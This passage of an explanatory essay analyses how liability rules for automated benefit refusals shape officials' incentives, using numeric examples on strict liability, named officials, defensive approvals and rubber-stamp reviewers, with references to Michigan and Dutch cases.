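If the central treasury pays, victims get their money but the head still prefers the worse system. Michigan's settlement worked roughly this way. Charging the department removes the gain if the charge averages more than 0.08 units here for each wrongful refusal. The vendor indemnity makes blame-shifting more attractive, unless the vendor charges so much for an unreliable model that the department looks elsewhere.

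Naming a responsible official directly prevents an agency head from reducing the blame for a mistake by letting a machine make it. But it doesn't compensate victims, so it works best together with strict liability. A law can determine who has to appear before a parliament or regulator and what penalties they may face, but it can't determine how much the public blames someone.

### When liability does harm

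Suppose a better model would wrongly refuse only 60 people. A named official who takes the same blame either way would have a burden of 6 units with the model and 10 with caseworkers, and would rightly choose the model. But if the department were strictly liable only for the model's mistakes, the burden with the model would be 60 × (0.04 + 0.20), or 14.4. The head would keep the caseworkers, and 40 more people a year would wrongly lose their benefits. Legislators could avoid this by applying the same liability to human and automated mistakes.

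Heavy liability can also discourage officials from using a helpful system if they are held responsible for its errors but get no credit for the mistakes it prevents. A person wrongly refused by a model can sue, but people it saved from a caseworker's error usually never find out.

Liability for only one kind of mistake encourages defensive decisions. Imagine a caseworker who thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being valid. If a wrongful refusal costs the department 10 units and a wrongful payment costs 1, the expected cost is 2 units for refusing and 0.8 for paying. The caseworker will therefore approve a claim that is probably invalid. The Dutch government similarly compensated thousands of parents it had not harmed.

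Departments may also protect themselves with paperwork, for example by hiring reviewers to sign decisions they have no time to read. A court would encourage this if it accepted the signature as proof of care. It could instead ask how many of the errors deliberately planted to test the reviewers they had caught.
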